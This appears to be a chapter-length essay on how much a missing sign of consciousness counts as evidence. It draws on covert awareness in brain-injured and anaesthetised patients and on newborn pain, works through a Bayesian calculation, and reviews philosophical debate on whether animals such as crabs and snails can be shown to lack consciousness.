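Doctors sometimes have to judge whether a person who shows no sign of consciousness is conscious. Unlike researchers who study crabs, they can occasionally check, because the patient answers through another method or recovers. Doctors can therefore roughly estimate how often a conscious person fails a reasonable test.

### Following instructions in a scanner

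In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman in a vegetative state. A road accident five months earlier had severely damaged her brain, and she showed no sign of awareness. The team scanned her with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time and, at other times, to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. The tennis instruction activated an area that helps plan movements, and the walking instruction activated areas that people use to picture places. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns when they followed the same instructions.

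Critics suggested that the word "tennis" had set off the activity automatically, much as a masked number can affect the brain of someone who has not seen it. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted until they told her to rest, and that hearing such words does not cause sustained activity like this in healthy people. A sceptic would have to claim that she understood a sentence, followed it for half a minute and stopped when asked, without experiencing any of it.

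The team later used the two kinds of imagery as a code for answering questions. Discover's *41 scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains* describes a man who had not spoken or made any intelligible response for five years after a traffic accident. When the researchers asked him simple questions, such as whether he had a brother, he imagined walking around his house for "yes" and playing tennis for "no".

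*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 brain-injured adults from six centres to find out how common such patients are. Trained staff assessed each patient at the bedside using a standard scale. Within a week of that assessment, researchers gave the patient commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with fMRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG), or both. Of the 241 patients who had followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands in the recordings.

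Just over half of those 60 patients had already shown signs of awareness. They were in what doctors call a minimally conscious state, and might follow a moving object with their eyes but did not obey commands. The published percentages imply that about 28 of 140 patients diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, or one in five, followed commands covertly.

The other 112 patients are more useful for judging the test, because they could follow commands at the bedside. Only 43 of them passed the scan or EEG test, so it missed 62 per cent of people who had already shown that they could do much the same thing. The test is demanding, since a patient has to remember the instruction and keep up the imagery for minutes. Patients' alertness also fluctuates, and the researchers set strict thresholds to limit false positives. Even healthy volunteers did not always pass, with rates ranging from 70 to 100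 per cent depending on the centre's method.

If the test missed the same share of the unresponsive patients, the 60 it detected would represent about 156 of the 241. That is probably too many, because the unresponsive patients may have had worse injuries and less for the test to detect. The 25 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, and fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than chance. Still, a doctor could not conclude from a failed test that a patient was unconscious. Most centres cannot offer the test, according to Mass General Brigham, so most diagnoses still depend on what someone sees at the bedside.

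### Answering by hand under anaesthesia

Anaesthetists often give patients a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who became conscious could not move to show it. In the 1970s Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique to get around this problem. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before injecting the drug, which keeps the drug from reaching the hand. During the operation, someone asks the patient to move that hand.

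*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) covers 22 studies with 1,131 patients, 393 of whom (about 35 per cent) responded at some point. Of the 485 patients whom researchers questioned later, only 30 remembered anything. Most of the studies were of low quality, and many used light anaesthesia. The figure is lower in ordinary practice. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports that 12 of 260 patients responded after the breathing tube went in, and five of the 12 signalled pain with a second squeeze. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything.

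Young adults respond to commands under general anaesthesia more often. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues tested 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 responded. About half of those 37 indicated they were in pain, according to Medical Brief. Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation* adds that nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

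A squeeze after a command could be a coincidental twitch, so Lennertz and colleagues also spoke a nonsense statement to each patient. Thirteen people moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. This difference only just reached statistical significance. The pain signals are harder to dismiss, because a patient who squeezes again to say that it hurts is answering a question about an experience, as Weiskrantz's patients did with their commentary keys.

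The anaesthetist Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that these patients rarely move their free hand of their own accord to alert anyone, even though they could. Lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no paralysing drug often move during surgery, but in two trials with 300 such patients, none responded to a command. Pandit suggests that partial paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the brain sends a signal to move and gets no feedback that most of the body has moved. On this account the technique partly causes the wakefulness it detects, and he declines to say whether the hand movements are signs of consciousness. If he is right, the studies overestimate how many ordinary surgical patients are conscious, but they still include people who answered at the time and could not say so afterwards.

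A patient who reports feeling nothing during surgery may have felt nothing or may have forgotten. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes how the anaesthetic etomidate affects mice that lack one type of receptor. The drug sedates them as much as it sedates normal mice, but does not impair their memory. The two effects therefore have partly separate causes, and a drug could in principle prevent a patient from remembering an operation without preventing the experience of it.

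### Operating on newborns

Newborn babies cannot report what they feel, either at the time or later. For decades many doctors believed that they could not feel pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding from the 1980s that in 77 per cent of operations to close a blood vessel near the heart, newborns received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants stop a baby from moving but do not relieve pain, so the doctors were suppressing movements that might have shown that newborns feel pain.

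Ferrier suggested that the rabbit's cry might be merely a reflex, and babies' reactions were explained the same way. IFLScience's *In 1985 a newborn underwent heart surgery without pain relief* quotes a historical review that partly blames Darwin, because he grouped infants with animals and treated their expressions as reflexes reinforced by habit. Fernández-Fontecha (2025), in *Infant Pain Denial*, traces the denial of infant pain through behavioural psychology and paediatrics up to 1950. But *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, says that as late as the 1980s many clinicians justified withholding pain relief by citing the risks of opiates, rather than evidence that babies were insensitive. Those risks are a better reason for withholding a drug, but they are not evidence of what the babies felt.

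Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues tested this practice in the mid-1980s. They operated on 16 premature babies under nitrous oxide and also gave some of them fentanyl, a strong opioid. In the babies without fentanyl, stress hormones stayed high for up to 24 hours. Those given fentanyl needed less help with breathing afterwards and had fewer complications. A trial of 36 newborns with a different anaesthetic, halothane, gave similar results. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* quotes the 1987 conclusion of Anand and his colleague Paul Hickey that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to older patients. Public pressure mattered too. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) credits Jill Lawson with bringing the issue to public attention. Her premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

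Anand's trials showed that surgery without anaesthesia was dangerous for newborns, which was enough to change practice whatever anyone believed about what newborns experience. The trials did not prove that newborns feel pain, because stress hormones can rise in response to nociception alone, and a drug that suppresses them could help a baby who felt nothing. Earlier doctors had mistakenly treated the lack of proof that newborns feel pain as evidence that they don't.

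Researchers now study newborns with much the same kinds of evidence that they use for animals. Psychologists adapted a method of coding adults' facial expressions of pain for use on newborns. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* reports that within days of birth, babies can tell their mother's voice from a stranger's and their own cry from another baby's, but it regards whether they are aware as unknown. Connections between the thalamus and the cortex, which many researchers regard as a foundation for consciousness, form at around 25 weeks of pregnancy.

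Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked people at two conferences whether newborns are typically conscious. Of the 247 who answered, 75 per cent said yes, 9 per cent said no, and the rest were agnostic. About 60 per cent chose behavioural markers as the best guide, as many chose neural markers, and 30 per cent chose theories of consciousness; respondents could choose more than one. On a separate question with no agnostic option, 74 per cent thought that at least some fish are conscious. Only about a fifth of registered participants responded, so the survey reflects opinion among interested researchers and is not evidence about babies.

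### Calibrating a brain measure on people who can report

Tests that use commands miss conscious people who cannot hear, understand or concentrate. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index, a measure that does not require the patient to do anything. They based it on the idea that consciousness depends on brain activity that is widespread and connected but varies across the brain and over time.

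To calculate the index, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a brief pulse into the cortex every couple of seconds while electrodes on the scalp record the response. A program estimates which parts of the cortex reacted and when during the first 300 milliseconds, and records this in a grid of ones and zeros, with places along one side and times along the other. A compression algorithm then measures how repetitive the grid is. If only a small patch of cortex reacts, or the whole cortex reacts in the same way, the grid compresses easily and the index is low. If many areas react in different ways, the index is high.

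*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) identified a value of the index that separates conscious people from unconscious ones. The researchers tested 150 people who could report their experiences, some healthy and some with brain injuries. They compared people who were awake, dreaming or under ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but able to describe experiences afterwards, with people in dreamless sleep or under other anaesthetics. A cutoff of 0.31 classified every person correctly.

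The team then applied the same cutoff to patients who could not communicate. The cutoff classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, along with 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the procedure on patients in Moscow, with Casarotto as one of the analysts. The index was high in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 who seemed unconscious. Six months later, Sinitsyn's team could follow up three of those four. One had begun to show signs of awareness and two had not improved.

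The perfect score among the 150 is less conclusive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit those same people. Still, no cutoff could have separated the two groups perfectly if their scores had overlapped, so the gap between them was real. The more serious problem is that nobody can calculate the index's accuracy for the vegetative patients, because they cannot report whether they are conscious. The nine with high scores may have been conscious, or the index may have been wrong about them. The calibration also relied on people saying after sleep or anaesthesia that they had experienced nothing, and the isolated forearm studies give reason to doubt some of those reports.

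Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, show that measures calibrated on one group can fail badly in another. They recorded EEG from six healthy volunteers who were awake, then awake but completely paralysed, then paralysed and deeply sedated. Several measures distinguished ordinary waking from sedation almost perfectly, but most of them classed the volunteers as unaware when they were awake and paralysed. One, which scores the complexity of ongoing brain activity, did so every time. These measures had partly been picking up electrical activity in the muscles. A measure based on alpha waves, a slower brain rhythm, was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, but six people are too few to rely on that figure. The team did not test the perturbational complexity index, which uses the brain's response to a pulse instead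 of its ongoing activity.

This is a concrete example, relevant to animals, of the indicator validity problem that Browning and Veit raised. The measures passed every test in the group researchers used to develop them but failed on people with the same kind of brain, because the two original conditions differed in muscle tone as well as consciousness. A bee differs from the people in any calibration study in far more ways than muscle tone.

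### From patients to animals

The clearest lesson for animal research is that a failure to respond is weak evidence that an animal is not conscious. People who understood English or French and had obeyed commands in the same week still failed the scan test more often than they passed it. An animal has more ways to fail, because it first has to work out from rewards what the experimenter wants.

Some tests of pain also depend on memory. Crook's octopuses had to remember for about five hours that a chamber was associated with a bad state, and a crab that learns to avoid a shelter has to remember the shock. An animal that suffered and then forgot, as some surgical patients may, would fail both tests. Wound care avoids this problem because researchers observe it while the injury is fresh.

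The human cases differ from the animal ones in other ways. A doctor asks whether a brain of a kind known to produce consciousness is still doing so, whereas the question about a crab is whether its kind of nervous system ever does. The patient's silence also has a known cause, an injury or a drug that stops intentions from producing movement, while a clam may have nothing to express. Most of these patients had also spoken for years, and Owen's test worked only because the woman had learned what "tennis" meant. So the finding that a quarter of unresponsive patients follow commands covertly shows that conscious creatures often fail tests, but it gives no reason to think that a quarter of unresponsive animals are conscious.

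Newborns are closer to animals in this respect, because they have no history of reporting and cannot obey a command. But their brains are human, though immature, and they grow into people who can report.

Even in humans, it is sometimes unclear whether living brain tissue is conscious. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect most of one side of the cortex from the rest of the brain and leave it in place with its blood supply. The patient can still talk, using the other side. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports slow waves like those of deep sleep in the disconnected part, which suggests that it is not conscious. Two brain-imaging studies found that its networks were still largely intact. One team took this to indicate a lower level of consciousness, and the other considered that the tissue might be an "island of awareness".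 The disconnected cortex cannot receive or respond to commands, and it will never recover the connections needed to report any experience.

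## How much a missing sign counts against consciousness

A failed test is weaker evidence that an animal is unconscious the more often conscious animals of its kind would fail it. Failing the scan test was weak evidence that a patient was unconscious, because most patients known to be conscious also failed it. Failing a test that conscious creatures almost always pass would be much stronger evidence.

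### The calculation

The calculation needs three numbers. The first, p, is the probability a researcher gives to the animal's being conscious before the test. The second, s, is the chance that the animal shows the sign if it is conscious. The third, f, is the chance that it shows the sign if it is not. If a proper test finds no sign, the new probability is:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

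The part before the slash is the chance that the animal is conscious and fails the test. The part after it adds the chance that the animal is not conscious and fails, so the result is the proportion of failures that come from conscious animals. If the test finds the sign, the new probability is ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

The table applies these formulas to three invented signs, for a researcher who starts undecided, with p at 0.5.

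| Kind of sign | s | f | Probability if the animal shows it | Probability if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Demanding | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Widespread | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Suppose a sign of consciousness is so demanding that few animals show it, conscious or not. In a group of 200 animals, half of them conscious, 20 of the conscious animals and five of the others show the sign. That makes 80 per cent of the 25 animals with the sign conscious, compared with 46 per cent (80 animals) of the 175 without it. A missing sign therefore lowers the probability of consciousness only slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent, because most animals lack the sign whether or not they are conscious.

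A widespread sign is weak evidence of consciousness because most non-conscious animals have it too. Its absence can still be a good reason to doubt that an animal is conscious, because a conscious animal would rarely lack it.

If an animal lacks three demanding signs, the probability that it is conscious falls from 0.5 to about 0.37, provided the signs are independent. Independent here means that showing one sign makes the others no more likely, both among conscious animals and among non-conscious ones. It would take about thirteen missing demanding signs to lower the probability to 0.10, which a single missing reliable sign does. Signs that overlap count for less. An animal without limbs cannot rub a wound, guard it or limp, so once we know that one of these signs is missing for that reason, the absence of the other two adds no evidence. If three demanding signs overlap completely, the probability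 is 0.46, the same as for one missing sign.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A researcher who began at 0.9 and found the reliable sign missing would end at 0.5, where the first researcher started.

### Looking and not finding

In *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, de Weerd (2024) reports that many people accept some form of the view that markers can only count in an animal's favour. He describes a strict version, in which a marker's presence can change how confident we are that a creature is conscious but its absence cannot.

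The strict version conflicts with a theorem of probability. Before testing for the demanding sign, the researcher expects one animal in eight to show it. One eighth of 0.80 plus seven eighths of 0.457 is 0.5, the probability she started with. The starting probability is always an average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so it lies between them. If finding a sign would raise the probability, then looking for it and not finding it must lower it, unless the researcher was already certain about the animal or about how the test would turn out.

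The same point holds without numbers. Suppose a researcher says that a pass would make her more confident that crabs are conscious and that a failure would make no difference. The test could then only increase her confidence, so she should already be more confident before running it.

Kristin Andrews has compared tests for sentience to a COVID test, which she treats as informative only when positive. Branding points out in *Can a marker approach exclude?* that a negative COVID test does make it less likely that someone is ill, so the comparison does not support her.

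The theorem shows that a missing sign must lower the probability of consciousness, but it sets no minimum, so the drop may be tiny. With the demanding sign, a pass raises the probability by 0.30. A failure lowers it by a seventh as much, about 0.04, because failures are seven times as common as passes.

Sober reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", using fossils as his main example. If two species share an ancestor, there must once have been intermediate forms, but few animals leave fossils, so biologists would often fail to find the intermediates even if they existed. A gap in the fossil record is therefore only very slight evidence against common ancestry. Sober measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable it is under each hypothesis, which doesn't require p. By this measure, the demanding sign is four times as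 likely in a conscious animal as in a non-conscious one, while its absence is only about 1.2 times as likely in a non-conscious animal. For the reliable sign, both ratios are nine.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer thinks probability does not explain everything scientists do with missing evidence. He criticises the view that absence counts only when scientists would strongly expect to find something. Those who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little hope of finding any, and Brewer argues that this is reasonable because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This is compatible with the theorem, since even a failure that most people expected counts slightly. Brewer's point also fits the squid that never groomed their wounds, because that finding raises the question of whether squid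 can tell where they are injured.

### Untested, failed and unsuited

The formula applies only if someone has properly tested for the sign. People also call a sign "absent" when nobody has looked for it, or when the test could not have revealed it, and each of these cases needs a different calculation.

If nobody has looked for a sign of consciousness in an animal, the probability that the animal is conscious stays the same. So the low grades of little-studied groups such as penaeid shrimps are no reason to think them less likely to be conscious. The eight-criterion scheme scores an unstudied trait and a missing one alike, and Fischer and colleagues recommend that it count good evidence that a trait is missing. Among the insect orders reviewed so far, they think this would affect only one study, which tested whether members of the order that includes bees value a painkiller.

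Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, separated missing data from evidence of absence when it compiled a database of 53 possible signs of consciousness in 18 groups of organisms. For each group and sign, its researchers first asked whether there were enough data to judge, and only then how likely the group was to have the sign. This distinction can be lost when such judgements are turned into probabilities of sentience. In the simulations described in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, signs marked "unknown" had no chance of being present, while signs marked "likely no" had a small one. An animal could therefore score lower if it had never been studied than if it had been studied with discouraging results. The document lists estimating the unknowns as future work.

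When nobody has studied a species directly, its relatives can still provide evidence. Fischer and colleagues give the example of fleas and scorpionflies. Nobody has looked for nociceptors in either, but their closest relatives, flies, have them, and every insect that scientists have examined has at least some of the genes for the ion channels involved. Fleas therefore probably have some of these genes too. This kind of inference is weaker for traits that evolve quickly. In one subfamily of bees, living in colonies with a division of labour evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times, so finding it in one species is weak evidence that a related species lives the same way.

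Researchers who fail to find a sign still have to ask whether their study could have detected it. A standard significance test cannot settle this. If injured animals do not avoid a place significantly more than uninjured ones, they may not avoid it at all, or the experiment may have used too few animals to detect the difference. Seth and Dienes (2017), in *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, recommend Bayes factors instead. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the animals avoid the place and that they do not. A figure strongly favouring the second is evidence that the sign is missing. A figure near one means that the data do not favour either hypothesis, and more animals are needed. So the lack of a statistically significant effect of masking in four rats does not show that the mask had no effect on their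 vision.

In the third case, the test does not suit the animal's body, senses or way of life. A conscious animal would then fail almost as often as a non-conscious one, so s falls towards f. When s equals f, the formula returns p, as if nobody had run the test. A morphine test would be of this kind if morphine does not relieve pain in crabs. The design of a task can have the same effect. If researchers had only ever let shore crabs reach one shelter at a time, they might have concluded that crabs cannot learn which shelter is dangerous.

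Fischer and colleagues suspect that designs of this kind explain some published negative results. Researchers could check for this by giving the animal a version of the task that has nothing to do with harm. If an octopus failed to avoid a chamber where it had been in pain, the result would mean little unless the same octopus could remember for as long where it had found food. Researchers can also move a test to a different sense. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, notes that masking occurs in hearing as well as vision, so masking tests might work on species that see poorly.

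### Why passing counts for more than failing

Dung holds that failing a test of animal consciousness is weaker evidence against consciousness than passing is for it. The tests he discusses look either for behaviour like ours or for advanced abilities such as selective attention, combining many kinds of information, and monitoring one's own uncertainty. A conscious animal could fail because it is not intelligent enough or because it behaves differently from humans. Several theorists also think that feeling needs little cognitive complexity. If they are right, many conscious animals would fail nearly all of these tests.

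In the table's terms, Dung's tests are demanding signs, with a low s and a lower f, and the arithmetic supports his position on signs of this kind. He is right about failing to monitor uncertainty, since many conscious creatures may be unable to monitor it. But his position doesn't hold for widespread signs, where failing counts for more than passing, or for reliable signs, where the two count equally.

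Dung extends his view to groups of tests. He thinks that if the abilities linked to consciousness in humans do not vary together in some animal, this would not count significantly against its being conscious. That is plausible if consciousness has different functions in different species. But failing a dozen suitable and largely independent tests would be considerable reason to doubt that an animal is conscious, even if each failure alone deserved little weight.

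### Where the numbers come from

All the figures in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any animal. Even p is hard to justify. After a long survey, Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, judged that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, but he called his own probabilities "made-up". Seth and Dienes reply to this kind of worry that a starting probability can itself rest on evidence, such as what is known of an animal's brain, and that stating it openly lets others challenge it. Researchers who disagree about p can still agree about what a test showed if they agree about s and f.

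To estimate f, researchers need creatures that are almost certainly not conscious. Dung describes a method by Mason and Lavery, who look at plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds that have lost the higher parts of the brain, and people who are unconscious or unaware of a stimulus. Mason and Lavery reject any test that one of these passes, and some of these can manage even some forms of trace conditioning. This is too strict, because a sign that some non-conscious creatures show is still evidence of consciousness if conscious creatures show it more often. The method also probably underestimates f, because an intact animal with a working brain can do far more than a severed spinal cord and might pass many more tests without feeling anything.

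Estimating s has the opposite problem, because it requires animals that are certainly conscious. Rethink Priorities suggests starting an argument by analogy from an animal such as a cow, whose consciousness few people doubt, but people are confident about cows largely because cows resemble us. De Weerd suggests learning from people with brain injuries. If someone lacks part of the machinery that a theory links to consciousness and still describes experiences normally, then an animal's lack of that part should count for less. This is a good way to correct the numbers for humans, but it doesn't directly measure how often a conscious bee would show the same sign.

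This uncertainty can have a large effect. Branding compares markers to a metal detector, which responds to gold but not to poorly conducting metals such as titanium. Suppose that the researcher's initial probability of 0.5 is split equally between consciousness that works as ours does and consciousness that works in some other way (multiple realization). The reliable sign appears in 90 per cent of animals with the first kind, but in only 10 per cent of those with the second, the same rate as in animals that feel nothing. Averaged over both kinds, s is 0.5. If the sign is missing, the probability of consciousness falls to 0.36 rather than 0.10, and most of that 0.36 is for the kind that the test could not detect.

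Dividing the 0.5 between the two kinds requires a judgement about how far an animal's consciousness could differ from ours, which the human evidence does not supply. Most researchers would give nearly all of it to the first kind for a macaque, but they have no measurement on which to base the split for a crab.

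## Whether any animal can be shown to lack consciousness

Missing signs of consciousness can make it less likely that an animal is conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether researchers could ever go further and conclude that the animal feels nothing. Branding calls this the exclusion question. On the symmetry view, well-tested absence of markers is evidence that an animal is not conscious, just as their presence is evidence that it is. On the asymmetry view, markers can be evidence of consciousness, but their absence is not evidence either way.

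Anyone who knew exactly which animals were conscious would also know which were not. Researchers usually ask only which animals they have good enough evidence to call conscious. Some of the others may be conscious even though nobody has good evidence that they are.

### Who holds which view

Branding counts Dennett, Tye, Veit, and Crump and colleagues as supporters of the symmetry view. Under Crump and colleagues' grading rule, sentience is "unlikely" when good studies have shown that nearly all the signs are absent. Dennett once wrote that if octopuses moved as clunkily as most robots do, we could rightly regard them as eight-armed robots with no experiences. Branding places the philosophers Jesse Prinz, Eric Schwitzgebel and Kristin Andrews on the other side.

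Branding warns that these labels describe papers more accurately than people. Brian Key's paper on fish, for instance, is about pain, and Branding extends its argument to consciousness in general. Andrews told Branding that she expects a mature theory of consciousness will be able to rule out some animals, though not soon, which technically makes her a supporter of the symmetry view. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what today's evidence allows rather than what is possible in principle.

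Taken literally, the asymmetry view is too strong, because if passing a test would raise a researcher's confidence that an animal is conscious, failing it must lower that confidence at least slightly. But failures might lower it by so little, or by such an uncertain amount, that they never justify a conclusion. Branding thinks people's views on this depend partly on where they get their markers. The table condenses a decision tree from his paper.

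| Where the markers come from | The symmetry view follows if | It also follows if |
|---|---|---|
| A theory of human consciousness | Only one kind of mechanism can produce consciousness | There are several kinds, but scientists can build a theory that covers them all |
| Resemblance to humans | The features that make us see a mind in others are a fair sample | The sample is biased, but some features count against consciousness |
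| A function of consciousness | Consciousness has the same function in every group of animals | The function varies, but phenomenal and access consciousness always occur together |

If neither condition in a row holds, markers from that source lead to the asymmetry view. Someone who accepts several sources should accept the symmetry view if any one of them leads to it. Branding accepts all three sources and thinks none of them leads to the symmetry view.

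### Markers from a theory of human consciousness

If scientists followed Dennett's advice to start with a theory of human consciousness, an animal without the features named in the theory would seem not to be conscious. Branding compares this to studying only wine openers that have a screw and two levers. The person studying them finds that the screw pulls up the cork, and concludes that no tool without a screw can open wine. Then a dinner guest opens a bottle with a tool that pumps air under the cork.

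Her theory was true of the openers she had studied but not of openers in general, because different mechanisms can do the same job (multiple realization). Crump and colleagues make a similar point about eyes, which are very different in crustaceans and mammals although both can see. If different mechanisms can also produce consciousness, a theory based on people applies only to people and to creatures that resemble them in the relevant ways. An animal with the right features is probably conscious, but we can't use the theory to judge whether an animal without them is.

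The wine drinker can correct her theory of what opens a bottle by trying every tool, sorting the ones that work into types and finding out how each type works. Nobody can test animals for consciousness in this way. To identify conscious animals beyond the familiar cases, scientists seem to need a general theory, but to build that theory they need to know which animals are conscious. Branding calls this circle the "Distribution Catch-22".

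Prinz's theory is that people consciously perceive something when attention makes a representation of it available to working memory, provided the representation is more processed than an isolated edge but less abstract than a category. He thinks mammals, birds and even insects probably have this process, but that the evidence for octopuses, fish and reptiles is thinner. He does not conclude that octopuses feel nothing, because researchers may not have found the process in them yet, and even if octopuses lack it, they may be conscious in some other way.

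Even scientists who agree on a theory have to decide how closely an animal must match it. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, points out that other species are unlikely to share the human arrangement exactly. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, raises the same difficulty for global workspace theory. In people, the workspace sends information to systems for speech, planning, memory and understanding other minds. An animal that lacks speech, or both speech and any understanding of other minds, might still have a workspace of the right kind. Evidence from healthy adults cannot show how many of these systems could be lost before experience disappeared, because healthy adults have them all.

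Some theorists respond by keeping several versions of a theory, from detailed to abstract, and treating a match with a detailed version as stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, an animal that does not match even the most abstract version is less likely to be conscious than one that lacks only the human details. But the theorist still has to judge how much weight to give each version.

The wine example also shows that a missing marker can be evidence. An object from a kitchen drawer that has no screw probably won't open wine, because spoons and whisks far outnumber air pumps. This inference is reliable because people know roughly what is in kitchen drawers. Nobody knows how many kinds of nervous system can produce experience, so nobody can say how reliable it would be to infer that a crab lacks consciousness because it lacks a marker.

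A supporter of the symmetry view has two replies. One is to deny that other mechanisms could produce consciousness, as Key does for pain without a cortex, but Key has to defend that claim against the evidence from birds. The other is to avoid the circularity by extending tests gradually from adult humans to neighbouring groups. Bayne and colleagues proposed this method, and when critics urged them to study animals, they replied that they "could not agree more" (Bayne and colleagues, 2024). The method could reveal mechanisms of consciousness that people lack, as long as the animals that have them still pass some of the tests that scientists already trust. But it would miss a creature whose experience came with none of the familiar signs, because that creature would fail every test. Gradual extension is therefore better at showing that more animals are conscious than at showing that the remaining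 ones are not.

### The garden snail

Schwitzgebel (2020) argues in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* that a theory of human consciousness might not settle whether snails are conscious. If scientists learned that human consciousness depends on three features, and found somewhat different versions of them in the snail, they would have to decide whether those versions were close enough without any report from the snail. A garden snail has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system and can apparently learn something about combinations of stimuli, but its learning is far less flexible than a pigeon's. It might fall between clearly meeting and clearly failing Ginsburg and Jablonka's standard of unlimited associative learning.

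Before applying any theory of consciousness, Schwitzgebel finds it plausible that snails are conscious, plausible that they are not, and plausible that the question has no yes-or-no answer. He thinks all three answers remain plausible after applying the theories, because every theory relies on a doubtful extrapolation from what one species, humans, says about itself.

Birch has given a reason to take the third answer seriously. Some materialists think consciousness is a physical property that we cannot identify just by analysing the concept. Several physical properties may fit the human case equally well, because they always occur together in fully conscious people. Other animals have some of these properties without the others, and our use of the word "conscious" may not settle which one we mean. On that view, there may be no fact about whether many non-mammals are conscious. Researchers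 could then complete every test on a snail and still be unable to conclude that it is or is not conscious. People who reject this kind of materialism can still hold that every snail either has experiences or does not.

### Markers found by resemblance

People recognise minds in one another without any theory, and Andrews builds her "dynamic marker approach" on this ability. Researchers first use introspection and social psychology to identify the features that make us see other humans as having minds, which are called initial markers. They then look for derived markers, which are features that tend to accompany the initial ones, such as certain brain regions, chemicals or behaviours. Animals that have derived markers become candidates for consciousness.

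Branding illustrates the method with an invented case in which a human-like facial expression is the only initial marker of consciousness, so the first candidates are humans and other primates. If researchers noticed that all of these have a prefrontal cortex, they could add that to the list of markers. Other mammals would then become candidates, though researchers would be less confident about them because they lack the expressions. If the platypus had few of the other markers, researchers would become less confident that it is conscious.

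Tests for markers start from a sample that human intuition has chosen. Branding compares this to training a computer program to recognise flowers by showing it only yellow daffodils, after which it may reject a purple pansy. Our sense of other minds may well have evolved to help primates deal with other primates, in which case it would be poorly suited to finding minds in other animals. Andrews makes this point about animals whose bodies move very differently from ours, including fish, spiders, bees and whales. She concludes that tests for markers can reveal some kinds of sentience but cannot distinguish sentient animals from non-sentient ones.

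That conclusion fits extreme cases better than the method's everyday use. Lowering confidence that the platypus is conscious because it has few markers means counting absence as evidence. Andrews reasons similarly when she expects people to doubt that a fluent chatbot is conscious once they see that it has no other marker. A biased starting sample is a good reason to give missing markers little weight, particularly in animals that look nothing like us, but the method could not work if they had none.

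### Features that count against consciousness

Someone who accepts that the sample is biased could still rule animals out by finding defeaters, also called negative markers, which are features that cancel or weaken the evidence for consciousness. The idea comes from Tye, whose rule is to assign the same causes to the same effects unless there is a reason not to, and a defeater is such a reason. Suppose a man behaved like anyone else all his life, but doctors discovered after his death that he had no brain. Tye thinks this would undermine the inference from the man's behaviour to his experience. He treats the nematode worm's tiny number of neurons as a real example of a defeater.

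Birch agrees that Tye's rule needs defeaters, or exceptions. In people, a conscious experience is often among the causes of learned avoidance, but nematodes and rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can also learn to avoid harm. Anyone who applied the rule without exceptions would have to attribute pain to both. Birch objects that Tye has no independent way to decide what counts as an exception.

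Tye concludes that lacking a cortex is not a defeater, citing children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. Merker interviewed carers and read thousands of their emails, which described the children recognising people and responding emotionally to their siblings. Critics reply that these children have varying amounts of cortex left, which may explain what they can do. Birch adds that if the evidence did show consciousness without a cortex, it would already support a theory like Merker's, and Tye's attempt to do without theory would be unnecessary.

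The problem is worse for crabs and bees. Tye finds no defeater in them, although their brains differ from ours throughout, not just in lacking a cortex. Birch says that without a theory of which differences matter, Tye has no principled reason to dismiss the ones in crabs and bees. Andrews raises the same problem for treating the lack of a central nervous system as ruling out consciousness. Someone who does so might be assuming, on theoretical grounds, that the function of consciousness is to combine and broadcast signals and that only a central nervous system can do this.

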